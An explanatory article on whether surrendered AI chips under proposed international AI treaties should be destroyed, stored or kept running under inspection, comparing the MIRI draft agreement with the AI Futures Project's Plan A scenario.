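# Keeping surrendered AI chips in internationally monitored data centers instead of destroying them

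## Surrendered AI chips: destroy them, store them or keep them running

Some researchers who regard advanced AI as a danger to humanity have proposed that governments agree to limit it and enforce the limit by controlling the specialized chips that companies use to build AI systems. Under such an agreement, owners would surrender chips to a government, a group of governments or a new international agency. The recipient could destroy the chips, switch them off and store them, or keep them running on permitted work while inspectors from other countries watched.

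A state could lose its AI chips in several ways. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction, carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Under its Article XI, the council of a new international agency could make a state that broke the rules relinquish AI hardware. Under Article XII, other states could take chips by force as a last resort. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published another draft agreement in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a state that wished to leave would have to give twelve months' notice, and during that year the remaining parties could take steps to prevent it from keeping the capacity to pursue superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task). That would probably mean taking its chips. Article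 XI of the treaty draft does not specify where relinquished hardware goes next.

### Accelerators, training and inference

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the large volume of parallel arithmetic that AI requires. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research institute Epoch AI, the H100's release price was $34,000, and a single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

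Developers use the same AI chips for training and inference, and an owner can switch them from one to the other. Training creates or changes a model by adjusting the billions or trillions of numbers inside it, step by step, until its performance improves. Inference runs a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing capacity about evenly between research and training, and inference for around a billion users. In 2024, a larger share had gone to research and training. Most of the difficulty with surrendered chips arises because states that want to allow inference on existing models but forbid the training of stronger ones cannot tell by looking at a chip whether its use is permitted.

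Training runs are usually measured by their total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, would prohibit any run above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about four times that figure. An H100 is rated at about 990 trillion half-precision operations a second, so a single chip would need some 32 years to reach 10^24. A thousand chips sharing the work perfectly would need twelve days. Real clusters would take longer because they fall short of their rated speed, but adding chips still greatly shortens the run.

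Those thousand chips also need fast connections. In a large training run they all work on one model and constantly exchange partial results, so slow connections leave them waiting for each other. Inference is less affected because requests are independent and a small group of chips can handle each one. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft lists limits on the bandwidth between chips among the ways to let a data center run inference while making prohibited training hard to carry out.

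### How many accelerators exist

Because chips differ in computing power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. The treaty draft compares chips by their speed in half-precision arithmetic and Epoch AI by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, but the choice seldom changes the ratio much. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of those were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two.

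These numbers are rough. According to the notes to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, companies do not consistently disclose their sales, most of the 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two, and the totals include chips that owners have since retired. Epoch AI thinks retirements have made little difference so far because most of the chips are new.

The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected it to grow two- to threefold in 2026, based on planned spending. From 20 million H100-equivalents, that would bring the total sold to between 40 and 60 million by the end of 2026. More recent entries that Epoch AI collects under *AI chips* are consistent with this. According to one from October 2026, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. According to another from November, computing capacity grew by a factor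 of 2.6 over the past year. Quarterly additions grew faster in 2023, roughly sixfold by Epoch AI's count, but they still double every nine months.

AI chips are concentrated among a few owners and in a few places. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracker covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global capacity, so inspectors with access to those sites would see a large part of the total. The rest is in an unknown number of smaller or less visible places.

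### Breakout and seizure

Breakout means breaking an agreement, openly or secretly, to reach a banned capability before others can stop it. Breakout time is how long that attempt takes to succeed. Seizure means that a host state, an invader or another group takes physical control of a monitored facility. Seizure is often the first step in a breakout, but a state could also break out with chips it had hidden, and a group that seized a data center might lack the engineers or electricity to use it.

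Breakout time matters only relative to the time other states need to notice a violation, agree on a response and carry it out. It also shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a fixed stock of chips would be three times as useful to a violator after one year and nine times after two. Their draft therefore restricts research into better training methods as well as chips. MIRI concedes that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so it relies mainly on controlling hardware.

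### Four things to do with the chips

Verified destruction means that the holder makes the chips permanently unusable in front of inspectors, who certify the result. The chips lose all their computing value. The treaty draft also forbids salvaging components unless the agency authorizes it, and counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. The remaining risk comes from chips that nobody surrendered and chips that have not yet been made.

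Chips in powered-off storage stay intact, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft provides for this wherever inspectors lack a reliable way to check what running chips are doing. The chips can't be used while they are in storage, but they could be used later. A state that seized them would have working accelerators, although it would need to install, power and connect them if they had been moved out of their data center for storage.

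The option's value depends on how long the agreement lasts. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appeared 3.9 years after the chip's release, and Scher and colleagues contemplate a halt of decades. After that long in storage, a chip would ordinarily be close to worthless commercially. But both treaty texts also restrict research into faster AI chips, and if those restrictions held, old chips would lose their value much more slowly than today.

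Under declaration in place, the owner keeps the chips where they are, registers them and admits inspectors. This preserves the hardware, the buildings and power supply around it, the owner's property rights and the services that run there. The remaining danger is that the host state has a complete, connected data center on its own territory, guarded by its own police, and can expel the inspectors whenever the agreement no longer suits it.

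A pooled facility is a data center that holds chips from several owners or states under shared supervision. It also keeps the chips in use, and it gives inspectors fewer sites to monitor. Shared staffing and a well-chosen location could make it harder for any one state to take over the facility. But pooling puts the large linked collection of accelerators needed for training in one place. Anyone who seized the building would get all the chips at once, including some whose previous owners could never have used them on that scale.

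### The case for destruction and the case for keeping the chips

Destroying surrendered chips would delay a country's return to dangerous AI development even if trust between the parties collapsed. An inspected data center is safe only as long as inspectors stay on site, their instruments work and governments react to an alarm, whereas destroyed chips require no further action. Scher and colleagues, who would let chips survive, acknowledge that the chips' existence may make breakout time too short for others to intervene, while a country that had to rebuild from nothing might need a decade or more. Because training methods keep improving, a stockpile that looked harmless when states signed the agreement could also become dangerous while under inspection.

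Those who would keep the chips can answer that most AI use is inference on existing models, which has large and immediate value. Accelerators are also used in biology, robotics and many other fields. States and companies will more readily sign an agreement that lets them go on using their property, and an owner who expects inspectors to crush a $34,000 chip has a stronger reason to hide it than one who expects to keep running it. Destruction is also irreversible, which is a drawback when the agreement's own drafters call its numerical limits guesses. One precedent is the uranium from dismantled Russian warheads that power stations burned as fuel. That uranium was first diluted so that it was no longer useful for weapons, however, whereas an accelerator that runs inference keeps its full capacity to train models.

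The two sides disagree more about the factories than about the chips. The estimate of a decade or more assumes that states dismantle the supply chain as well as the existing stock. Destroying only the stock achieves much less. The stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the chips in it at the end of that year had been sold during the year. By Epoch AI's figures, shipments of Google's TPU chips through one supplier, Broadcom, came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, new shipments would replace a hundred thousand destroyed H100-equivalents in under five days. If new accelerators keep flowing into inspected data centers, the world already depends on the inspectors, and destroying the surrendered chips lowers the danger only a little. If production stops, each remaining chip matters far more, both to its lawful users and to anyone planning a breakout.

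Scher and colleagues favor keeping the chips because they are optimistic that strong verification tools and the political will to enforce the rules would together be enough. They acknowledge that they may not have struck the best balance. Their optimism is a judgment about how governments would behave under pressure, which no AI agreement has yet tested.

Three questions separate the options. The first is how much value the parties keep, in services, property and the freedom to change course. The second is how quickly a state or group could reach a banned capability if it seized the chips or broke the agreement using its own. The third is governance, meaning who owns the chips, which country they are in, who guards them and who can order them switched off. An option can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, declaration in place requires the least governance because ownership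 does not change, but for the same reason it leaves a would-be violator in possession of the chips.

### The drafts so far

No country has surrendered AI chips under an international agreement, and no agency exists to receive them. The annotations to the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft point out that nuclear negotiators in the 1960s could give inspection duties to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was then a decade old, while negotiators of an AI treaty would have to create an inspectorate. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that political will was also missing.

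Both detailed drafts published so far require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a facility that the state has declared and opened to inspection. A large data center can meet this requirement without moving its chips. The chips that have to move are mainly those in small clusters, which are spread over too many sites for inspectors to cover. Moving them into fewer, declared sites is called consolidation, and the treaty draft gives the agency power to demand more of it. Each state would consolidate chips within its own jurisdiction, and the chips need not change owner. A pooled facility for surrendered chips would be a variant that goes further, because it would hold chips from different states and no single one of them would be in charge of it.

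## The MIRI draft agreement: chips in declared and inspected facilities

The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would leave most of the world's AI chips running. Its fifteen articles would ban large training runs and some research, and three deal directly with the hardware. Article V would consolidate existing chips in declared facilities, Article VI would track new chips from the factory to those facilities, and Article VII sets out how inspectors would check what the chips do there. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections and keep the records, under a council whose only initial members would be the United States and China.

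### Article V: gathering the chips

Article V applies to every "covered chip cluster", which is any set of AI chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in one place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a task over any network. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building exceed the limit, as does one Nvidia NVL72 server rack. Smaller sets may stay where they are, without inspection, as long as nobody combines them or rotates them among sites to avoid the limit.

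Once the agreement takes effect, each state has 120 days to find every covered cluster on its territory and bring it into a facility it has declared to the Technical Body. By the same deadline, it must submit a register listing the chips' locations, types, quantities, any serial numbers, and the connections between them. It must update the register at least every 90 days.

Foreign inspectors watch the consolidation. They check inventories, travel with domestic officials who are moving chips, and can ask for records of who held the chips at each stage. Once the chips are consolidated, a state must give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, at home or abroad, and wait for the Technical Body's approval. In an emergency, the state may move the chips first and report afterwards, and the Technical Body then verifies the move.

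Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the Technical Body has certified their destruction, and no state may destroy chips unsupervised. Otherwise, an owner could easily move a batch to a hidden site by reporting it as scrapped. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them and uses them elsewhere.

Owners keep title to their chips. A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can normally keep operating where it is if its operator can install the security and monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 have to move into larger facilities, and their owners then use them remotely, as cloud computing customers do. The draft does not settle what happens to clusters between those sizes. Moving the small clusters may take a while because the receiving facilities might need to build more space first.

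Governments could subsidize electricity to encourage owners to move their chips, or buy the chips outright. If an American owner refused both, the government could take the chips by eminent domain, for which the Fifth Amendment requires fair payment.

### Why the limit is 16 chips

The chip limit follows from the draft's limits on training. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and its code may use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. The drafters therefore had to set the chip limit low enough that a person using chips out of the inspectors' sight could not get near 10^24 FLOP in a reasonable time.

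An H100's rated speed of 990 trillion half-precision operations a second roughly doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, which developers now also use for training. Scher and colleagues assume that real runs reach half of the rated speed. The halving cancels the doubling, so each chip contributes about 990 trillion operations a second and 16 chips contribute 1.58 × 10^16. The rest is division:

- 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
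- 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

An unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size could therefore reach the lower threshold in about a week, but would need two years of uninterrupted work to reach the upper one. Larger clusters would reach both thresholds proportionally faster, so MIRI's proposal would register the largest ones first.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Target date for registering clusters of this size |
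|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last column does not fit Article V, which gives states 120 days to deal with every covered cluster. In the authors' timetable, owners should have reported everything by day 100, but the authorities would then spend up to two years tracking down clusters of 16 to 100 chips. The authors seem to expect states to miss the deadline for the smallest clusters, and the draft does not specify whether that would be a violation.

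Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover very few private individuals, and nobody would break it by accident by owning a lot of old gaming consoles. Scher and colleagues treat the number as provisional and say the Technical Body might have to cut it to eight.

One reader of the draft objected that the limit seemed a bit too low. The largest training runs of the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The reader calculated that 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to do that much computation, and they would also lack the memory to train a model of that size. Since those runs had caused no catastrophe, the reader thought a limit of about 64 chips would be safe. Even if training methods became ten times as efficient, 64 chips would take around 50 years to repeat one of those runs.

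MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the draft sets its ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, 500 times lower than the largest existing runs. The team chose this number because nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence, and because some frontier models already seemed close to dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons. A cluster's capacity should therefore be compared with the ceiling rather than with the largest runs, and 64 chips would pass the ceiling in six months.

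The objection also depends on how fast training methods improve. It allows for a tenfold gain in efficiency over 50 years, but at the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, that gain would take about two years. MIRI believes that the recent trend has been faster. At the threefold rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year, and to two after the second, to give the same protection. A limit of 64 chips might well be safe if the draft's ban on research into better training methods held for decades, but even 16 would soon be too many if the ban failed.

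A limit this low is also hard to enforce. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably detect clusters of 16 chips, and hopes that a training run lasting two years would be noticed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes counting a cluster's memory as well as its speed, because someone evading the limit could otherwise train a model over the internet on thousands of small clusters, each under the limit.

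### Finding chips that owners do not declare

A cluster's size mostly determines how hard it is to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate any data center above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because such a site covers a lot of ground, needs its own electrical substation or something similar, and gives off heat that satellites can detect. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 chips and expect those below 100 to be hard to find. Satellite images and electricity records don't help at that scale, so the authorities would have to rely on reports from owners, sales records from chip and server makers, and police work such as undercover purchases.

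A government that searches its own territory can compel people to answer questions. Foreign inspectors have less power, and the government they are checking may be the one hiding the chips. Inspectors could sample sales records, interview data center technicians and visit factories with a suspiciously large electricity supply. The paper mentions aluminum smelters, which use about as much power as a large data center and could hide one. The draft also obliges states to offer asylum to whistleblowers, who may be the best source on a secret state project, since even a small one needs electricians and cooling engineers.

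Some chips are already unaccounted for. The paper estimates that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. That is 0.5% to 5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted as sold worldwide by the end of that year. Even 100,000 would be enough for 6,250 clusters of 16, the largest size the draft allows outside inspection. Most of the other chips should be easier to account for because they are in a few very large facilities.

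### Article VI: new chips

Registering the existing stock would achieve little if new chips could go unregistered. Under Article VI, inspectors track each AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared facility. They also monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need in large quantities. If inspectors cannot track what a factory makes, it must stop making AI chips until they can.

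Scher and colleagues consider this part of the plan feasible because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only two or three of its plants probably support the process behind most AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. They note one exception, China's growing domestic chip industry. This exception matters because American negotiators would want to inspect that industry most.

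Members would normally be able to sell AI chips to each other but not to outsiders. The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines, which even members could sell to each other only with the council's unanimous consent. A factory can make chips for many years, while each chip is useful for only a few. The stricter rule is meant to prevent a state from joining, building up its own chip industry with imported equipment, and then leaving.

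The council may also cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year, to stop states from accumulating hardware that would shorten a later breakout. The cap would allow enough chips to replace old ones and expand modestly for approved uses. The draft neither requires a cap nor specifies its size, which is a serious omission because the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. After a few more years of such growth, even under full inspection, the largest states would have several times as much hardware for a breakout without any state having violated the agreement.

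If monitoring the factories proved impossible, the MIRI proposal would instead ban new AI chips altogether. Inspectors would still have to watch the factories to make sure they had stopped production or switched to other products.

### Article VII: what the chips are doing

Because counting chips does not show what they are computing, Article VII gives inspectors the right to continuously verify all chip use at declared sites. Their main task is to determine whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one.

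Inspectors and cameras are the most familiar monitoring tools. The IAEA operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place on nuclear equipment and material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. In a data center, inspectors and cameras could confirm that nobody had carried chips out or rewired the racks, but they could not see what software was running.

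Instruments outside the chips can measure power use, heat and network traffic. Heavy traffic between chips suggests training. But Scher and colleagues expect such measurements to give only clues, and think real assurance would need several methods at once.

Operators would also have to declare what they run. Inspectors would rerun some of the declared jobs with the same code and data and compare the results. A mismatch would mean the operator did something other than what it reported. The earlier version of *Article VII*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, placed this rerunning at a facility belonging to the international agency, but in the MIRI draft the Technical Body only coordinates it.

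Re-running declared jobs can expose false declarations, but it can't detect work that was never declared. An operator could declare its inference jobs truthfully and train a model on the same chips at night. Inspectors would therefore need to compare the declared work with how busy the chips had been. If a site declared light use but drew full power around the clock, that would suggest undeclared work. Re-running also requires access to code and data, which may include users' private messages, trade secrets or military information. The draft calls for narrow, secure procedures for this access but leaves the details for later.

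Inspectors can also restrict the chips so that there is less to detect. With the training methods of 2025, chips connected by slow cables can still answer users' requests but can hardly train a large model. The Technical Body could also limit the chips' speed, memory bandwidth or numerical precision. The purpose of limiting precision would be to separate AI work from other kinds of computing.

Slow cables look like the most practical of these measures, because an inspector can check a cable by looking at it. But researchers keep finding ways to train models over poor connections. The draft bans research into training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, and the cables' effectiveness depends on that ban. Slow cables also do nothing about a model that is already capable enough to advance AI research through inference alone. According to the draft, that problem had not clearly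 arisen by August 2025.

If the Technical Body decides that it cannot verify what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. The authors describe research on AI verification as nascent, and no inspectorate has yet used these methods together in a working data center under an international agreement. A cautious Technical Body could reasonably order a large share of the chips switched off in the first months. Those chips would effectively be in powered-off storage, at least until the inspectors gained enough experience.

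Military and intelligence data centers are especially difficult to monitor because many exceed 16 H100-equivalents and their owners do not want foreigners inside. Article VII lets the Technical Body rely more on automated instruments and less on inspectors' visits at sensitive sites. The major powers would probably not sign without a concession like this. But inspectors would then have the least access to the places where a government could most easily run a secret project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a different problem, that states may regard unequal treatment as unfair.

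### Controls built into the chips

Chips that could monitor themselves would make much of this unnecessary. A chip with the right hardware could report its location and the kind of work it was doing, or run only with permission. Inspectors could then supervise it remotely, and the owner would not have to move it.

Current chips cannot reliably support location tracking. Some have secure components that could do so after a software update, but owners can decline the update. The paper says the protection would probably not withstand an attack by a government, and that such tracking would be useful mainly against private parties trying to evade the rules.

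Scher and colleagues take their estimates for better controls from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report estimates that ideal controls would take two to five years to develop, while less secure versions might be ready within months. Both estimates assume that a capable state might secretly try to break the controls but would face major consequences if caught. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025, more than a year after the report, so they counted the full two to five years from then.

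Once the controls are developed, they still have to be installed in the world's chips. Waiting for factories to produce new chips with the controls built in might take another four years. The authors hope that technicians could retrofit existing chips in one or two years, if states already knew where the chips were. Development and retrofitting together would then take three to seven years. Throughout that time, the chips would have to stay in declared facilities with inspectors physically present.

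Unlike the earlier *Article VII*, the MIRI draft includes remote deactivation among the possible controls. If inspectors could not verify compliance, the council could disable the chips remotely. But the council acts only by consensus, so the United States could not use this power against China without China's agreement, or vice versa.

MIRI's notes on withdrawal describe two designs stronger than the one in the draft agreement. Washington and Beijing could install switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. Alternatively, every new chip could need regular permission from several states, which would stop granting it to a state that left the agreement. Both designs would reduce the need to act quickly in a crisis, but hackers could target a switch built for a foreign government, and a military that depended on the chips would strongly object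 to it. The draft includes neither design and keeps to what MIRI calls minimal deterrence.

### Why the draft does not destroy the chips

Scher and colleagues twice consider destroying the chips and decide against it. They estimate that destroying both chips and factories might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, because building a new chip industry would be slow and conspicuous. This assumes that training methods do not improve much in the meantime. Because they think inspectors can track chips and verify their use, they do not find the extra delay clearly worth losing everything that AI chips do now.

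This conclusion is modest, and the evidence on both sides is thin. The paper gives no calculation for the decade and no estimate of the value of the services that would disappear. It also says that the aim was to find a plan governments might accept, and that the chance to keep using AI chips is meant as a reason to join.

Destroying chips requires tracking them just as much as keeping them in monitored facilities does, since a chip must be found before it can be destroyed. If the search misses 5% of the world's chips, those chips stay hidden whether inspectors supervise the rest or destroy it. Legal chips, however, make illegal ones somewhat harder to detect. Under a total ban, a single AI chip in a warehouse would prove a violation, while the draft lets anyone own sixteen. A legal industry also supplies hidden projects with trained technicians and spare parts. These are advantages of destruction,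 though they seem small compared with losing all AI services.

The reliance on enforcement is a bigger problem. The paper acknowledges that methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones. Once a state expels the inspectors, their cameras and test runs are no longer useful, and the outcome depends on how fast other governments act.

Under the draft, a state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to respond, but 10,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 FLOP threshold in 28 hours. The threshold is deliberately cautious, and passing it would not by itself produce a dangerous model, so other governments would have longer than 28 hours to act, though nobody knows how much longer. They would also not have to wait for the procedure, since Article XII allows any member to act on credible evidence, with sanctions first where time permits and military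 force as a last resort.

Inspectors can demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, but the council must approve each of these challenge inspections by consensus, so the United States and China can each veto an inspection of their own territory. To compensate, the draft has both countries run independent verification programs with their own intelligence services and gives both of them everything the Technical Body learns.

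Consolidating chips makes enforcement easier because other states can watch a few large facilities more closely than many small ones, and can disable them faster. According to the MIRI paper, a government that knows this will be less tempted to break out. That seems plausible for most countries. But by Epoch AI's figures, about four-fifths of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and China, and an attack on data centers in either would be an attack on a nuclear power. The paper's optimism about political will is therefore least reasonable for the two states that hold the most chips.

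The draft does allow for destruction when a state withdraws. During its twelve months' notice, the departing state must, under supervision, either send its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad to a custodian the council approves or make them permanently unusable. The paper adds that cooperating would help the state avoid the use of force. But a state leaves an agreement like this one either because it no longer trusts the others or because it wants the chips for something forbidden, and in both cases it has little reason to give them up. The paper also notes that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

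Scher and colleagues compare keeping nearly all the chips with scrapping nearly all of them, but give little attention to options in between. A ban on large training runs would free a great deal of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity in 2025 for research and training. Some of the freed chips would move to inference, where demand might well absorb them. Any that remained idle would be worth little to the public, but would be as useful as the busy ones to a government attempting a breakout. The draft lets owners keep these surplus chips, but states could destroy them and still keep most of the benefit that Scher and colleagues want to protect.

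## The Plan A scenario: more chips, under joint US and Chinese control

Scher and colleagues want to keep the world's AI chips but limit their number, while the AI Futures Project wants to keep them and build many more. The project is a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that runs year by year to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast, but Plan A is a recommendation, which the group's *AI 2040* announcement calls "the least bad plan we currently know of".

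The Plan A scenario assumes that the American government decides wisely. Everyone else, including the Chinese government, is meant to behave realistically, and cheats if cheating looks worthwhile. In the scenario, an agreement delays superintelligence until 2040, whereas the race between companies would otherwise have produced it in 2030.

### From registration to the halt switch

According to the blogger hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure under the agreement. The whole world then stops new training runs, probably by limiting data centers to inference, and resumes training only after long negotiations, in the early 2030s.

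Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a little of Plan A but is not listed as an author, describes its hardware rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Factories that make AI chips register with their government and admit inspectors. Buyers such as Google do the same, and need further permission to resell the chips. Data centers also register, and must be very secure against hackers to pass inspection. A data center that trains models must also post basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database, and someone must be able to prove that it runs the code it claims to run.

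In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander agrees with MIRI that new chips are easy to control because the industry is so concentrated. Existing chips take more work. Most are in data centers too big to hide, and the plan is to trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander reports the team's estimate that 98.5% of existing chips could be found this way, though nobody has measured this. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the team's modeling of covert projects as a best guess, on which many members had different intuitions.

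Smuggling is one reason to doubt the 1.5% figure. If Scher and colleagues' upper estimate of a million H100s smuggled into China is right, those chips alone exceeded 1.5% of the world's stock in 2025. But the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, and those million chips would be only 0.5% of them. The target therefore looks easier to hit in 2029 than now, as long as sellers keep good records in the meantime.

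Both governments then move the traced chips into licensed data centers, called whitesites in the scenario. Each side sends auditors to the other's sites to check that monitoring equipment is installed and that nobody has tampered with it. Other auditors at the factories make sure that new chips also go to whitesites. The equipment would do much the same job as the monitoring in Article VII of the MIRI draft, and Alexander expects that preparing it will take one or two years.

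Eventually, cryptographic software on the chips would let either the US or China stop them at any time. That technology might not be ready when the agreement starts, so the sites would at first have cruder kill switches or be easy to stop in some other way.

The largest difference from the MIRI draft is that either government can disable the chips alone, whereas MIRI's council could do so only by consensus. Plan A relies on remote switches, which MIRI considered but left out of its draft. If the switches worked, a government that seized a data center and expelled the foreign auditors would gain little, because the other government could still turn the chips off. But they would have to withstand tampering by a government with physical possession of the chips and plenty of time. Scher and colleagues thought that controls this secure would take three to seven years to develop and retrofit.

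### Why the authors call the deal trustless

The agreement in the Plan A scenario is "trustless", meaning that each side can safely sign it while assuming that the other will cheat as hard as it can. The United States and China would each be able to audit at least 98.5% of the other's chips, so neither could secretly train a dangerous model on those chips. Up to 1.5% of each country's chips could still go unaudited.

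Plan A assumes that China does hide some chips. In its branch about a covert Chinese project, the project has roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents. By the arithmetic behind the MIRI draft's chip limit, that many H100s would pass the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 34 minutes and would repeat the largest training runs of 2025 in 12 days. Plan A accepts this risk because it expects that the project would not reach superintelligence for more than a decade. The project would have about a quarter of one percent of the world's chips, and Plan A assumes that computing power largely sets the pace of AI research.

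Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the deal is not trustless. Each government would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules of evidence and the other side's willingness not to use inspections for spying. He is right that the evidence depends on trust, but "trustless" fits the halt switch better, because a working switch can halt the chips whatever the other side intends.

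Friedman also points out that, by the project's own assessment, many of the essential systems do not exist yet, and core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Alexander's one or two years must therefore be counted from when serious work begins.

### Why Plan A needs more chips

Plan A gives several reasons for not choosing a permanent halt, which would need fewer chips. Arms control agreements break down over time. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, in 2023, and it expired in 2026. A hidden AI project would also get closer to success every year. Better hardware and methods will eventually let a university-sized cluster do what now takes a data center the size of a town, and inspectors could not find every such cluster.

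Plan A calls for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek to resume training models after the pause, in monitored data centers and under a capability ceiling that the United States and China raise together. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, the companies would stop again and spend some years using large numbers of these models to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

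AI models can improve because researchers find better training methods or because companies use more chips. The Plan A scenario favors using more chips, because a data center can be switched off or blown up, while a method, once known, can leak to a hidden project and cannot be taken back. It would therefore require companies to publish their algorithms, which would give them less reason to spend money on finding new ones. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a podcast host reported that one of the scenario's authors had since conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic research must come from regulators rather than publication.

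The result is an enormous amount of hardware. One of the scenario's caps, for inference without the strictest privacy rules, is 100 billion H100-equivalents, or 5,000 times the number sold by the end of 2025.

Other countries agree to follow the rules, with little say in making them, and in return receive data centers on their territory, access to the models and part of the income. Alexander calls this a nice gesture, not a strict necessity, but it also serves the plan's aim of keeping any one company or country from pulling ahead. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. American citizens would receive a dividend pegged to computing power, rising from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. These are the scenario's most speculative numbers, but they show how much of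 what the plan offers its supporters depends on keeping the chips running.

### Chinese chips in Canada, American chips in Mongolia

So many chips would be dangerous if the agreement collapsed, so the scenario includes a plan, called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, to ensure that the chips wouldn't survive a collapse. In the passage hardlyworking1 quotes, China builds its new data centers in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country's chips are somewhere its rival could easily invade. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move on the Chinese data centers, and China would destroy its chips to keep them out of American hands. China could likewise move on the American data centers in Mongolia. The host countries receive money, jobs and a share in the AI economy.

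The plan thus still relies on destruction, but as a threat, so the chips keep their value for as long as the agreement lasts. This works only if the owner can destroy them before soldiers get in. An attacker who captured a site intact would gain a huge number of working chips and leave its rival without them, so each side has a motive to try a surprise attack. A remote switch held by the owner would help if the attacker couldn't jam or remove it first.

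The arrangement covers new data centers, so it gets stronger as the stock of chips grows. If the stock reached 200 million H100-equivalents in 2029, as in the scenario, it would have more than doubled each year since 2025. If that pace resumed after the pause, chips built under the deal would outnumber the older ones in about a year.

Mongolia also has very little electricity. One reader put its grid at about 2 gigawatts, a figure from a chatbot. That would run at most two million chips at a kilowatt each, with no power left for the rest of the country. The authors replied that the new power stations would be built there along with the data centers.

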